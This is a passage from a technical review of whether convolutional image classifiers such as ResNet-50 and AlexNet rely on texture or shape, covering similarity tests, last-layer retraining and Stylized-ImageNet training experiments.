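The test used the pooled features of ResNet-50 v2 (a slightly revised ResNet-50) and the last convolutional output of AlexNet. The table's last column gives each network's shape bias when its features are the input to a classifier trained on ImageNet.

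| Network and training | Shape | Texture | Both | Neither | Shape ÷ (shape + texture) | Shape bias at the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, labels | 10.2% | 12.6% | 1.4% | 75.8% | 45% | 30% |
| AlexNet, rotation | 13.4% | 10.2% | 1.8% | 74.7% | 57% | 47% |
| AlexNet, exemplar | 3.6% | 30.6% | 1.6% | 64.3% | 11% | 30% |
| ResNet-50, labels | 4.3% | 60.5% | 2.2% | 33.0% | 7% | 22% |
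| ResNet-50, rotation | 3.3% | 42.7% | 1.0% | 53.0% | 7% | 32% |
| ResNet-50, exemplar | 0.3% | 40.8% | 0.3% | 58.6% | 1% | 14% |
| ResNet-50, BigBiGAN | 15.9% | 34.9% | 4.6% | 44.6% | 31% | 32% |

The 60.5% is high given how few images could count as texture matches. An average image has about 47 possible texture matches, 63 possible shape matches and 1,055 images that match neither, so with random features "neither" would win almost every vote. In the ordinary ResNet-50, texture matches won the vote for about 726 of the 1,200 images, even though they make up only 4% of the candidates. Shape matches won it for about 52.

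AlexNet was close to balanced, with about 151 images labelled by texture and 122 by shape. Fair coin tosses would produce a gap at least this large about one time in twelve. This doesn't show that AlexNet's design treats the cues more equally, because the test used a different kind of layer for AlexNet. Its last convolutional output keeps spatial positions, and Euclidean distance compares each position with the same position in the other image. Knives at different angles don't line up, and neither do the wrinkles in two photographs of elephant skin. This probably explains why three quarters of the images matched neither cue.

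Averaging over positions removes this obstacle for texture but helps less with shape, so some of ResNet-50's grouping by texture may come from the averaging itself. Testing its pre-pool features could show how much, but Hermann and colleagues report results only for the two layers above them.

The networks trained without class labels differ a good deal. Rotation training made ResNet-50's features group less by texture, but no more by shape. The exemplar ResNet-50's features grouped only about four images by shape rather than texture. The altered copies in its training were random crops, two thirds of them in greyscale. Two crops of a cat are more likely to share fur than an outline, which may be why the features group mostly by texture.

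Among the ResNets, BigBiGAN came closest to an even balance between texture and shape. It trains one network to turn lists of numbers into pictures and another to turn pictures into lists of numbers. A list that describes a whole picture presumably has to include some of its layout. BigBiGAN's features still grouped the images by texture more than twice as often as by shape.

### A test from child psychology

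Tartaglini and colleagues adapted a test used with young children. An experimenter shows a child an unfamiliar object, gives it a made-up name such as "dax", and asks which of two other objects is also a dax. One has the same shape and the other has the same surface. From about the age of two, children tend to choose the object with the same shape.

The version for networks uses three pictures: an anchor, a shape match and a texture match. The researchers computed the penultimate-layer features of each picture and compared them by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

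$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

A trial counts as a shape decision if the anchor is more similar to the shape match than to the texture match, and as a texture decision otherwise. Shape bias here is the share of shape decisions among all trials, so a network with no preference would score 50%.

Tartaglini and colleagues drew 28 sets of three for each of the 1,200 images (33,600 trials) and averaged the results over three such draws. The ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of about 2%. Euclidean distance and the plain dot product gave very similar results.

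### Why 2%, 7% and 22% are not on the same scale

Tartaglini and colleagues describe 2% as an even stronger texture bias than the roughly 20% at ResNet-50's output. The comparison is less straightforward because they counted two images as a match only if the images came from the same source photograph, so two cats from different photographs were not a shape match. Their test therefore measures whether a copy of the same cat or a copy of the same elephant skin has more influence on the features. The output score depends on whether the network names the class "cat" or "elephant", which requires it to connect the picture with cats or elephants in general.

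Two images are easier to match by texture if they share a texture photograph and by shape if they share an object photograph, but sharing probably helps texture matches more. Style transfer gives images made from the same texture photograph very similar Gram matrices, and pooled features, much like Gram matrices, are sums over positions. Images made from the same object photograph have contours in the same places, but averaging discards the contours' positions.

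Hermann and colleagues excluded these pairs, and shape still won only 7% of the cases that either cue decided. But the exclusion can't account for the whole difference between 2% and 7%. The nearest-neighbour test includes about 63 possible shape matches and about 47 possible texture matches, and one unusually close neighbour can affect the result. The triplet test instead compares one random shape match with one random texture match. The five-way vote may have the opposite effect, because it can hide a cue that supplies only one or two of the neighbours.

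The output score depends on the classifier's weights as well as the features, allows only 16 answers and ignores images where the answer matches neither cue, so subtracting 2% or 7% from 22% doesn't measure how much the final classifier shifts the result towards shape. But all three scores are far below 50%, and the nearest-neighbour result shows that the grouping by texture doesn't depend on shared photographs.

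The estimate from Islam and colleagues' data in the previous section points the same way. It attributes about 62% of the variance in ResNet-50's pooled features to texture, 15% to the object photograph and 23% to everything else. If these contributions simply add up and the total variance is 1, the average squared distances from the anchor are roughly

$$d^2_{\text{shape match}}=2(0.62+0.23)=1.70,\qquad d^2_{\text{texture match}}=2(0.15+0.23)=0.76.$$

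The shape match is farther away because it differs from the anchor in texture, which causes most of the variation. For the ResNet-50 trained on stylised ImageNet, the same calculation gives a distance of 1.06 for the shape match and 1.54 for the texture match, so its pooled features should group images by shape. This is only a prediction, because neither of the two similarity studies included this network.

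Some other networks may already group images more by shape than by texture. The ratio that Oliveira and colleagues calculated for 624 models exceeds 50% only when features correlate more strongly between images with the same object photograph than between images with the same texture. The models with the best ImageNet accuracy had the highest ratios, around 55%.

### Fading the background

Tartaglini and colleagues suspected that the textured background caused much of the preference. They laid a white mask over the background and varied its opacity, $\alpha$, in six equal steps from 0 (the original image) to 1 (a completely white background).

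Shape bias rose in every network each time the background was faded further. The ordinary ResNet-50 remained texture-biased until the background was completely white, when its shape bias reached about 60%. This is close to the 66.3% that Wolff and Wolff found at the output with a white background. Tartaglini and colleagues repeated the fading experiment with the original scoring of output classes and found a very similar pattern.

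Three other networks scored between 70% and 80% on white. Two were vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare the patches with one another. One transformer was trained on ImageNet labels, and the other was a version of CLIP. The third network, SAYCam-S, was a convolutional network trained without labels on video from a camera worn by a young child.

A ResNet-50 trained with DINO, a method that uses no class labels, scored nearly 100% on white. It had a weak shape bias even on the original images, where the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 2%. A ResNet-50 with random weights also had a weak shape bias. These networks all average over positions in the same way, so averaging alone can't make features group by texture.

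Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that DINO's high scores may come from its training, which blurs photographs and changes their colours. Hermann and colleagues had found that blur and colour changes raise shape bias in ordinary training. Their exemplar ResNet-50, trained with only crops and greyscale, grouped almost entirely by texture. This contrast with DINO fits the suggestion, though the two networks were tested differently.

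### What does an untrained network match?

The untrained network's preference for the shape match can't reflect anything learned about objects. A shape preference on this test therefore isn't enough to show that a trained network has learned about object shape.

The features of an untrained network contain some information about images. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) tested untrained networks on pictures of a large letter built from small copies of another letter. A probe could identify either the large or the small letter from ResNet-50's pre-pool features about 25% of the time, and slightly less often after pooling, compared with 4.3% by guessing.

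Tartaglini and colleagues thought the untrained network might be responding to overlapping pixels, since the anchor and the shape match have the same object in the same place. To check this, they scaled the objects to between 20% and 100% of their original size. They kept all the objects in the centre in one version and placed each at random in the other.

With centred objects at 20% size, every network had a shape bias of 90% to 100%. At full size, the range was 60% to 100%, and the ordinary ResNet-50 fell the most. When the objects had random positions, the results varied more, but every network scored above 50% at every size. Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that pixel overlap doesn't explain the preference for shape.

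The scores for small objects are the weaker part of this evidence. At 20% size, a 224-pixel-wide image shrinks to about 45 pixels wide and can keep little of its texture. Every trial has to count as either shape or texture, so a texture too small to make out produces shape decisions by default. Tartaglini and colleagues similarly suggest that larger objects show a larger and more detailed patch of texture.

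Randomizing the objects' positions leaves another possible shortcut, the amount of white background. The anchor and the shape match have the same outline, so they have the same amount of white. The texture match usually shows a different object, with a different amount. Because pooled features are averages, they could reflect the amount of white wherever the objects are placed. Some of the preference on white backgrounds could therefore come from an object's area rather than its shape. Giving all the objects the same area would rule this out.

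### Unfamiliar shapes

The objects in the children's test are new, so Tartaglini and colleagues combined 16 simple unfamiliar shapes with 16 textures from a photographic album. Each of the 256 resulting pictures had 15 shape matches and 15 texture matches, and testing each picture with every possible pair of one shape match and one texture match gave 57,600 trials. They filled each shape with a random patch of its texture, so two pictures with the same texture no longer showed the same patch in the same place.

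Shape bias was lower than with familiar objects. With centred shapes, every network preferred shape at the smallest size, but most moved towards texture as the shapes grew, and some ended up texture-biased. The DINO network moved further towards shape instead, and Tartaglini and colleagues leave open why.

When the shapes had random positions, most networks made fewer shape decisions, but the ordinary ResNet-50 behaved as before. The untrained ResNet-50 stayed close to 50% at every size. This makes area a less likely explanation in this version of the test, although the simple shapes may have been more alike in area than cats and bicycles are.

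The ordinary ResNet-50, the label-trained transformer and CLIP all made more shape decisions than their untrained counterparts. ImageNet training therefore seems to make ResNet-50's features more sensitive to shape when the texture covers only the object. On the original images, training instead lowers the score from slightly above 50% to 2%. Training may make the features more sensitive to both cues, and the amount of texture in the image may then determine which cue affects the distance more.

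### The same test on more networks

In 2025 Aubret and Triesch extended the triplet test to many more networks in *Do vision models perceive objects like toddlers?* They applied texture only to the object, using 160 outlines of familiar objects and the 16 unfamiliar shapes, so the 2% and 7% for the original images still come only from the two older studies.

On familiar objects, the strongest networks had about the same shape bias as three-year-olds. This comparison is approximate because the children's results came from an earlier study with different objects. DINOv2, a newer network trained without labels, was similar to networks trained on labels or captions, so training on language isn't necessary.

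Aubret and Triesch also noticed that the untrained ResNet-50 scored lower on the unfamiliar shapes than on the familiar ones. Every shape is new to an untrained network, so the unfamiliar set must be less favourable to shape decisions for reasons other than familiarity. They corrected for this by multiplying every network's score on the unfamiliar shapes by 1.334, a step they call naive.

The correction raises the score of a network with no preference from 50% to about 67%, and it raises any score above 75% to more than 100%. Aubret and Triesch's finding that the best networks match or exceed toddlers on unfamiliar shapes depends on this correction, but the ranking of the networks does not change because the same factor applies to all of them. Convolutional networks generally kept more of their shape bias on unfamiliar shapes than transformers did, but the ordinary ResNet-50 was one of two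 exceptions, so its results may be a poor guide to convolutional networks in general.

Another of their experiments tested what kind of shape the features capture. They took silhouettes of nine kinds of animal and made a version of each with the upper half facing the other way. They then checked whether the altered silhouette was still most similar to an intact silhouette of the same animal. For nearly all the networks, the alteration made hardly any difference. Only networks trained on very large collections with loose labels, such as hashtags, were clearly more sensitive to it than BagNet-9, whose patches are too small to show how the halves fit together. A network can therefore have a high shape bias in the triplet test by matching ears and legs, without capturing the overall arrangement of the body.

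### Why a probe can still read the shape

In the previous section, a linear probe recovered the shape class from ResNet-50's late features for about two thirds of the images. This is compatible with a shape bias of 2% because the two tests measure different properties of the same vectors.

The made-up network from the first section, with a shape number of ±1 and a texture number of ±10, shows why. A trial could use the following three pictures.

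| Picture | Features | Distance from anchor | Cosine with anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor: cat with elephant skin | (1, −10) | 0 | 1 |
| Shape match: cat with cat fur | (1, 10) | 20 | −0.98 |
| Texture match: elephant with elephant skin | (−1, −10) | 2 | 0.98 |

The texture match is closer in every such trial, by both distance and cosine, so the shape bias is 0%. A probe can still identify the shape every time by giving the texture number a weight of zero.

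The same holds for any number of features. Suppose an invertible matrix $A$ changes the features from $z$ to $Az$. A probe with weights $u$ can adjust to the change without any loss, because

$$u\cdot z=\big((A^{-1})^{\mathsf T}u\big)\cdot(Az).$$

However, the distance between two images changes from $\lVert z-z'\rVert$ to $\lVert A(z-z')\rVert$, so a different image can become the closest. If $A$ multiplies the shape number by 30, the shape match in the example is still 20 away, but the texture match moves from 2 to 60 away. The features now group the images by shape, although they contain the same information as before.

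Saha and colleagues used this freedom when they separated content from style in Swin-Base's features. A pure rotation would not have changed the distances between whole vectors, but it could have gathered the shape information into a few coordinates.

Trained networks can also represent one property much more strongly than another that is equally useful. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones to report an easy property, the value of one entry, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned both perfectly. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment in which the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance in the penultimate layer and the hard one for about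 5%.

The networks still used the hard property, even though it accounted for only a small share of the variance. By shifting the features along the direction that encoded it, the researchers could reverse the network's output for the hard property without affecting its output for the easy one. This took a smaller shift than reversing the output for the easy property, as expected if a small difference in the features already determines the output.

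The 2024 study also trained image networks to identify the colour, texture and shape of a single artificial object. After the final pooling, colour dominated in plain convolutional networks and shape dominated in ResNets, although both learned shape most slowly. With three objects per image and a different task, colour and texture explained more variance than shape in both types of network. The cue that dominates pooled features therefore depends on the images and the task as well as the network.

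The strength of a property does matter to anyone who reuses the features. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the features of the small networks, using labels that the easy and hard properties predicted equally well. The classifiers relied on both properties about equally when both predicted the label only weakly, but when both predicted it well, they relied mostly on the easy property, which took up more of the variance. If pooled features from photographs behave the same way, a new classifier trained on images where shape and texture agree would tend to rely on texture, even though it could have used shape.

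## Does the texture preference arise in the final classifier or before it?

Much of the texture preference seems to arise before the final classifier, although the classifier adds to it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, retrained only the final classifier of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, using images whose texture was unrelated to their class. The shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. When all the layers of a ResNet-50 are trained on such images from the start, its shape bias is 81.4%.

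### Three places where the preference could arise

ResNet-50's convolutional layers turn a cue-conflict image into 49 vectors, which the network averages and the final classifier weights to produce class scores. Any of these three steps could favour texture, and the expected results depend on which one does.

- The classifier hypothesis is that the pooled features hold usable information about both cues, but the final classifier gives texture too much weight. If so, new weights on the same features should be enough to make the network name the shape, at little cost in ordinary accuracy.
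- The averaging hypothesis is that the network detects the shape at some positions, but texture covers more positions and wins the average. If so, the shape bias should depend on how much of the picture the texture covers, and the shape class should come top at some positions even when the network's answer is the texture.
- The feature hypothesis is that the 49 vectors already represent texture much more strongly than shape. If so, classifiers trained in the same way on different networks' features should differ in shape bias, and a new classifier on ResNet-50's own features should achieve little.

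More than one of these can be true.

### An example with 49 positions

Suppose an image of a cat with elephant skin produces evidence of 2 for "elephant" at all 49 positions, because the texture fills the picture. It produces evidence of 6 for "cat" at the 12 positions around the head and ears, and none elsewhere. Each class score is the average of its evidence over the 49 positions.

| Where the texture is | Score for "elephant" | Score for "cat" | Answer |
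|---|---|---|---|
| All 49 positions | 49 × 2 / 49 = 2.00 | 12 × 6 / 49 = 1.47 | elephant |
| 20 positions | 20 × 2 / 49 = 0.82 | 12 × 6 / 49 = 1.47 | cat |

At each position where it occurs, the evidence for "cat" is three times as strong as the evidence for the texture class, but the texture class scores higher when the texture fills the picture. The two classes tie when the texture covers 36 positions.

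Changes other than trimming the texture could also make the network answer "cat". A new classifier could raise the evidence for "cat" at the 12 positions from 6 to just over 8.2, or different convolutional layers could detect the cat at 17 positions instead of 12. So if changing one step makes a network name the shape, that doesn't prove that step caused the preference.

### Evidence about averaging

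The closest real counterpart to the example is an experiment by Wolff and Wolff, in which a white background made ResNet-50 prefer shape. When they also left out pictures in which part of the object was missing, such as a knife without its tip, the shape bias rose only from 21.4% to 23.2% with the original background, but from 66.3% to 72.8% with a white one. Similarly, when texture is everywhere in the example, detecting the cat at two more positions raises its score only to 1.71, which is still too low to change the answer. A little more shape evidence changes the answer only when the two scores are already close.

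However, a white background changes the vectors on the object as well as the average, because each of the 49 vectors depends on a wide area of the picture. Tartaglini and colleagues found that fading the background also shifts the similarity of penultimate-layer features towards shape, so the effect doesn't require the final classifier.

A more direct approach is to look at the scores at each position before they are averaged. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, did this by applying the final classifiers of several networks to each position separately. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50 classified 80.3% of whole images correctly, but the correct class ranked first at one or more positions on the object in 94.3%. The difference was larger on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers usually get wrong. ResNet-50 classified only 7.2% of these images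 correctly, but the correct class ranked first at some position in 38.9%.

Karjauv takes this as a sign that averaging hides evidence the network has. The comparison favors single positions, because the correct class needs to rank first at only one of dozens. The network's top five guesses for the whole image include the correct class for 95.1% of the ordinary photographs, so looking at single positions recovers little that the average had lost. On ImageNet-A, the top five include it for only 24.8% of images, so averaging does seem to lose some of the evidence there.

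The results also support the example's assumption that the evidence for an object is patchy. Within the boxes marking objects, the correct class ranked first at only 33.7% of positions. But Karjauv did not test cue-conflict images, so we don't know how often an image that ResNet-50 classifies by texture has positions where the shape class ranks first.

Another test is to change how much the weaker responses count. *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* (2023) kept only the strongest responses in each channel, set the rest to zero, and found that shape bias rose. It rose further when training continued with the restriction in place. The example shows why this could happen. If each class has one channel carrying its evidence and only the 12 strongest responses in that channel are kept, "elephant" falls from 2.00 to 0.49 while "cat" stays at 1.47.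 But the study applied the restriction in one or more layers inside the network, so it also changed what later layers received. The result is therefore consistent with the averaging hypothesis but doesn't isolate the effect of the final average.

Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because AlexNet doesn't average over positions and still favours texture. Averaging also doesn't always lead to a texture preference, since the untrained and DINO-trained ResNet-50s average over positions but didn't favour texture in the similarity tests.

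### A new classifier trained on ordinary labels

Hermann and colleagues froze the convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, reset its three fully connected layers and retrained them on the same labels. The network's shape bias went from 30.6% to 29.9%, and its accuracy stayed at 57.0%. They also replaced the three layers with a single linear layer that read the last convolutional output directly, and did the same for AlexNets whose convolutional layers had been trained without class labels.

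| How AlexNet's convolutional layers were trained | Shape bias, three new layers | Shape bias, one linear layer |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 29.8% | 33.2% |
| Rotation | 47.0% | 51.1% |
| Exemplar | 29.9% | 31.7% |

(The study gives the label-trained network's score as 29.9% in one place and 29.8% in another.)

Changing the type of classifier changed the shape bias by two to four percentage points, while using rotation features instead of label-trained ones raised it by 17 or 18 points. The single linear layer has a separate weight for every position, so it can treat positions differently, yet with label-trained features it still favoured texture two to one. It may still behave somewhat like an average, because the training photographs show objects in many places and training would therefore tend to give different positions similar weights.

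The small change after retraining doesn't rule out the classifier hypothesis. The new layers learned from the same photographs as the old ones, and in those photographs cat fur nearly always comes with a cat's outline. If training on them leads a classifier to give texture too much weight, it should do so again. The result does rule out the possibility that AlexNet's texture preference was an accident of how its original classifier turned out.

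The original AlexNet was trained on random crops that could be very small, but its fully connected layers were retrained on crops that kept most of the photograph. This retraining did not raise the shape bias. When Hermann and colleagues trained entire AlexNets on centre crops instead of random ones, the shape bias rose by about nine points. The two kinds of larger crop were not identical, but the comparison suggests that small crops increase the texture preference mainly through the convolutional layers.

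### The same kind of classifier on different features

Hermann and colleagues took ResNet-50 networks trained by different methods and, for each one, trained a new linear classifier on the frozen pooled features, using the ordinary ImageNet labels. One of the methods, SimCLR, was not in the earlier tables. It trains a network to give similar features to two copies of the same photograph that have been altered by cropping, changing colours and blurring.

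| How ResNet-50's features were trained | Shape bias | Shape matches | Texture matches | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplar | 14.4% | 7.5% | 44.7% | 41.8% |
| Labels | 21.9% | 13.5% | 48.2% | 75.8% |
| BigBiGAN | 31.9% | 17.7% | 37.7% | 55.4% |
| Rotation | 32.3% | 14.2% | 29.8% | 44.4% |
| SimCLR | 37.0% | 17.3% | 29.4% | 69.2% |
| Labels, with SimCLR's alterations | 40.4% | 23.1% | 34.0% | 76.3% |

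The shape bias ranges from 14.4% to 40.4% although the classifiers all learned the same task, so the features clearly affect it. Random answers can't explain most of this range, though they could explain some of it, because they pull low scores towards 50% and the classifiers using features trained without labels are less accurate. If every answer that matched neither cue came from guessing evenly among the 16 categories, removing the guesses that happened to match a cue would leave a shape bias of about 9% for exemplar, 19% for labels, 28% for rotation and 35% for SimCLR.

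These results still don't show that the preference comes from the features alone. A classifier trained on new features also has new weights, and it could treat the two cues differently in each network.

The network in the last row, trained with both labels and the altered photographs, had an even higher shape bias than SimCLR. This suggests that SimCLR's higher shape bias comes from the alterations rather than from the absence of labels. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020) reports another test of networks trained without labels, most of which had a strong texture bias. SimCLR networks again had a weaker texture bias, with a shape bias of about 39% to 42%.

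What a network is trained to treat as similar can have a larger effect. *Learning Dense Correspondences between Photos and Sketches* (2023) reports a shape bias of 20.1% for a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet labels and 28.9% for one trained to match altered copies of photographs. Training on photographs and sketches together raised the shape bias to 46.4%, probably because a photograph and a sketch of the same object share contours but hardly any surface detail. But this training changed both the task and the images, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

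### Texture in every stage of ResNet-50

Islam and colleagues applied their method to each of ResNet-50's five stages, and their dimension counts further support the feature hypothesis. The table gives the share of dimensions that the method assigned to each cue.

| Stage | ImageNet: shape | ImageNet: texture | Stylised ImageNet: shape | Stylised ImageNet: texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 42.2% | 12.5% | 42.2% |
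| 2 | 14.1% | 40.2% | 14.1% | 40.6% |
| 3 | 14.6% | 39.5% | 14.8% | 39.5% |
| 4 | 15.3% | 37.9% | 17.7% | 34.7% |
| 5 | 17.0% | 33.8% | 26.2% | 23.3% |

The comparison between the networks is more informative than the percentages. Texture outweighs shape at every stage of the ordinary network, and training on stylised images reverses this only in the last stage. The two networks therefore differ before their final classifiers.

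These counts probably describe averaged features, so they don't cleanly separate the effect of the convolutional features from the effect of averaging. But averaging can't explain the difference between the two networks, since the researchers treated both the same way.

### Retraining the last layer on stylised images

A stronger test of the classifier hypothesis requires retraining the classifier on images in which texture doesn't predict the class. Kirichenko and colleagues used Stylized ImageNet, which repaints each ImageNet photograph in the style of an unrelated painting. They computed the pooled features of all 1.2 million repainted photographs with an ordinary ResNet-50 and trained a new linear classifier on them. They also trained a classifier on the repainted and original photographs together.

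| What was trained | Training images | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | Original | 21.4% | 76.0% |
| Last layer only | Stylised | 34.0% | 65.1% |
| Last layer only | Both | 30.6% | 74.5% |
| Whole network | Stylised | 81.4% | 60.3% |
| Whole network | Both | 34.7% | 74.6% |
| Whole network | Both, then original | 20.5% | 76.8% |

Retraining only the last layer, with stylised images alone, raised the shape bias by 12.6 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 10.9 points. Texture's share of the matches fell from 78.6% to 66.0%, so the network was still clearly texture-biased. Training the whole network on the same images raised the shape bias by 60 points, so retraining the last layer achieved about a fifth of that increase.

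Training only the last layer did much better by comparison when the training set included both kinds of image. It raised the shape bias by 9.2 points, 69% of the 13.3 points gained by training the whole network, and lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points. The share is high partly because the whole network's gain was also small. Texture remains useful as long as the training set includes ordinary photographs.

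Retraining the last layer of a vision transformer on both kinds of image raised its shape bias by less, from 36% to 39.9%, with no loss of accuracy (79.2% before and 79.7% after).

A new classifier might achieve more than 34.0%, because Kirichenko and colleagues did not tune theirs for shape bias. They tried three batch sizes, chose the one that gave the best accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and left the other settings alone.

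### Does 34% mark the limit of the features?

The features can support a much higher shape bias if the classifier learns from cue-conflict images. Hermann and colleagues trained a probe to name shapes from ResNet-50's pre-pool features, and it was right on 66.2% of its test images. An answer can't match both cues, so the probe named the texture in at most 33.8% of them, and its shape bias was at least 66%. Its test set reused many shape photographs from its training set, and a probe on the pooled features was less accurate, but these features don't force every classifier to prefer texture.

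Training on the painted images may be a poor way to make a classifier ignore elephant skin. The classifier can learn from them that brushstrokes and canvas patterns don't predict the class, but they contain few real animal textures paired with the wrong shapes. If fur and brushstrokes affect different directions in the feature space, the classifier could learn to ignore brushstrokes and still use fur. This would also explain why Park and colleagues could make classifiers on frozen features follow mostly the object or mostly the texture, since they trained and tested with the same kind of artificial texture.

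A comparison with another kind of misleading cue suggests that the features are nevertheless part of the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues developed their method on problems such as Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The background suits the bird in 95% of the training pictures. A ResNet-50 trained on them classified only 74.9% of pictures correctly for the most difficult combination of bird and background. Retraining its last layer on a small set in which all combinations were equally common raised this to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% of a leading method that trains the whole network to do well on every combination.

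A new last layer was enough for backgrounds, but for texture it fell far short of training the whole network. One reason may be that birds and backgrounds mostly occupy different positions in the image. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the score for a Waterbirds picture was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, so a linear classifier can reduce the contribution of one without much affecting the other. An object's shape and surface texture occupy the same positions, and the convolutional layers may mix them in ways a linear classifier can't undo.

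Kirichenko and colleagues attribute more of the texture preference to the last layer. They point to the network in the bottom row of the table, which was trained on both kinds of image and then again on ordinary photographs. It does better than an ordinary ResNet-50 on several tests, including artistic renderings of objects, yet its shape bias is only 20.5%. They suggest that it has good shape features but that its last layer gives more weight to texture.

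The counts by Islam and colleagues make this less likely. They examined the same kind of network and assigned 376 dimensions to shape, compared with 349 in an ordinary ResNet-50 and 536 after training on stylised images alone. So the extra training on ordinary photographs had left the features much closer to those of the ordinary network. These features were also no better than ordinary ones for drawing object outlines in stylised photographs (44.5 against 45.7). The final training changed every layer, so the low shape bias doesn't show what the last layer does by itself.

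### Later experiments with a frozen network

Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) later trained new classifiers on images that contain little texture. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, they froze an ImageNet-trained ResNeXt-50, a close relative of ResNet-50, and trained only its last layer on six small sets of images. The network reached 92.9% accuracy on black-and-white silhouettes from 70 classes and 54.5% on sketches from 100 classes, with 20 sketches per class.

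The features of an ordinary network can distinguish many silhouettes once the classifier has been trained on them. This supports part of the classifier hypothesis and suggests that the original networks did poorly on silhouettes partly because the images were unfamiliar. But a silhouette has no competing texture, so high accuracy here doesn't show which cue would determine the network's answer when shape and texture conflict.

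Sawada and colleagues then changed the features without retraining the convolutional layers. ResNeXt-50 has a max-pooling step near its input, which keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood. They spaced the sampled points farther apart to cover a wider area and trained a new last layer. They also tested a network that had learned its convolutional weights on ImageNet with more widely spaced filters.

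| Accuracy of a new last layer | Silhouettes | Sketches | Traffic signs | Textures | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary features | 92.9% | 54.5% | 84.7% | 46.6% | 71.5% |
| Wider max-pooling | 93.4% | 53.6% | 86.4% | 42.9% | 58.7% |
| Wider filters, trained on ImageNet | 95.0% | 57.6% | 85.8% | 46.8% | 45.0% |

There is only weak evidence for Sawada and colleagues' claim that the wider max-pooling shifts the network towards shape. Accuracy rose by only 0.5 points on silhouettes and fell on sketches. The larger losses on textures and dog breeds could mean that the network uses texture less, or that the frozen filters work poorly on input they never trained on. The network with wider filters gained on both silhouettes and sketches, which fits the feature hypothesis, because the new last layers trained on the same images. Neither network was given the cue-conflict test, so the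 size of any change in shape bias is unknown.

### The comparison nobody has made

None of these studies measures how much of the texture preference the final classifier adds. That would require applying the same class-level score to one network's pooled features and output, using the same images for both.

The nearest-neighbour test by Hermann and colleagues comes close to answering this question, but it scores the features by a vote among neighbours and the output by learned categories. This makes it hard to explain why the label-trained and rotation-trained ResNet-50s have the same score in the neighbour test but differ by ten points at the output. Their classifiers may use similar features differently, or the neighbour test may miss a real difference between the features.

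Tartaglini and colleagues also count matches differently in their feature and output tests. Oliveira and colleagues compared features and output in 624 models, but they tested the output on the cue-conflict images and the features on a stylised version of PASCAL VOC.

Researchers could easily test this by averaging the pooled features of ordinary photographs for each of the 16 categories, then assigning each cue-conflict image to the category with the nearest average. They could compare the resulting shape bias with that of the network's own classifier on the same images. The result would depend on how they measured distance, so it would be worth trying several measures. Applying the final classifier to each of the 49 positions in these images would show how often the shape class scores highest at individual positions but not after averaging.

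## Does the preference come from the training data or from the convolutional design?

Training data has by far the larger measured effect. ResNet-50's shape bias ranges from about 20% to 90% depending on how researchers prepare its training pictures, and most other designs also favour texture when trained on ordinary photographs. Design still sets limits, because a network that processes only small patches can't learn a whole outline from any data. *CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026) makes the stronger claim that the convolutional design itself is the root of the preference.

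### Repainted photographs

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that networks learn texture because texture alone is enough to classify ImageNet images. They tested this by making Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which texture no longer predicts the class. They repainted every photograph once, in the style of a randomly chosen painting from a collection of 79,434.

The slow style transfer behind the cue-conflict images would have taken far too long for over a million photographs, so they used a faster method called AdaIN. It passes the photograph and the painting through a trained network and gives each channel of the photograph the painting's average and spread. If $x$ holds a channel's values for the photograph and $y$ its values for the painting, the new values are

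$$\sigma(y)\,\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}+\mu(y),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean over positions and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. A second network turns the result back into a picture. High values stay where they were, so outlines mostly survive. Using a different method from the one behind the test images also meant that a network couldn't score well just by getting used to the quirks of one method.

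Training on these repainted pictures raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. Geirhos and colleagues started with a network already trained on ImageNet and gave it 60 more passes through the repainted pictures, because this worked better than starting from random weights.

They also checked that the repainting had removed the local evidence, using BagNets, Brendel and Bethge's networks that see only small patches. The table shows how often the correct class was among a network's top five guesses.

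| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet-33 | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet-17 | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-9 | 70.0% | 10.0% |

A patch 9 pixels wide can show fur but hardly any outline, so BagNet-9 has little useful information left once style transfer replaces the fur with brushstrokes. But BagNet-33 is still far more accurate than the 0.5% expected from guessing, so some useful contours fit into 33 pixels. A high shape bias after training on such images may therefore come partly from local pieces of shape.

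The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 16.4% on the repainted pictures, while the one trained on them scored 82.6% on ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues take this as a sign that shape features generalise well. The comparison is uneven, though, because the second network had already trained on the ordinary photographs.

Geirhos et al. conclude that the texture bias is "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data". Their experiment shows that ResNet-50 can favour shape when texture is useless for classifying the training images. It doesn't show which cue the convolutional design would favour if both were equally useful.

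### Learning shape when the labels require it

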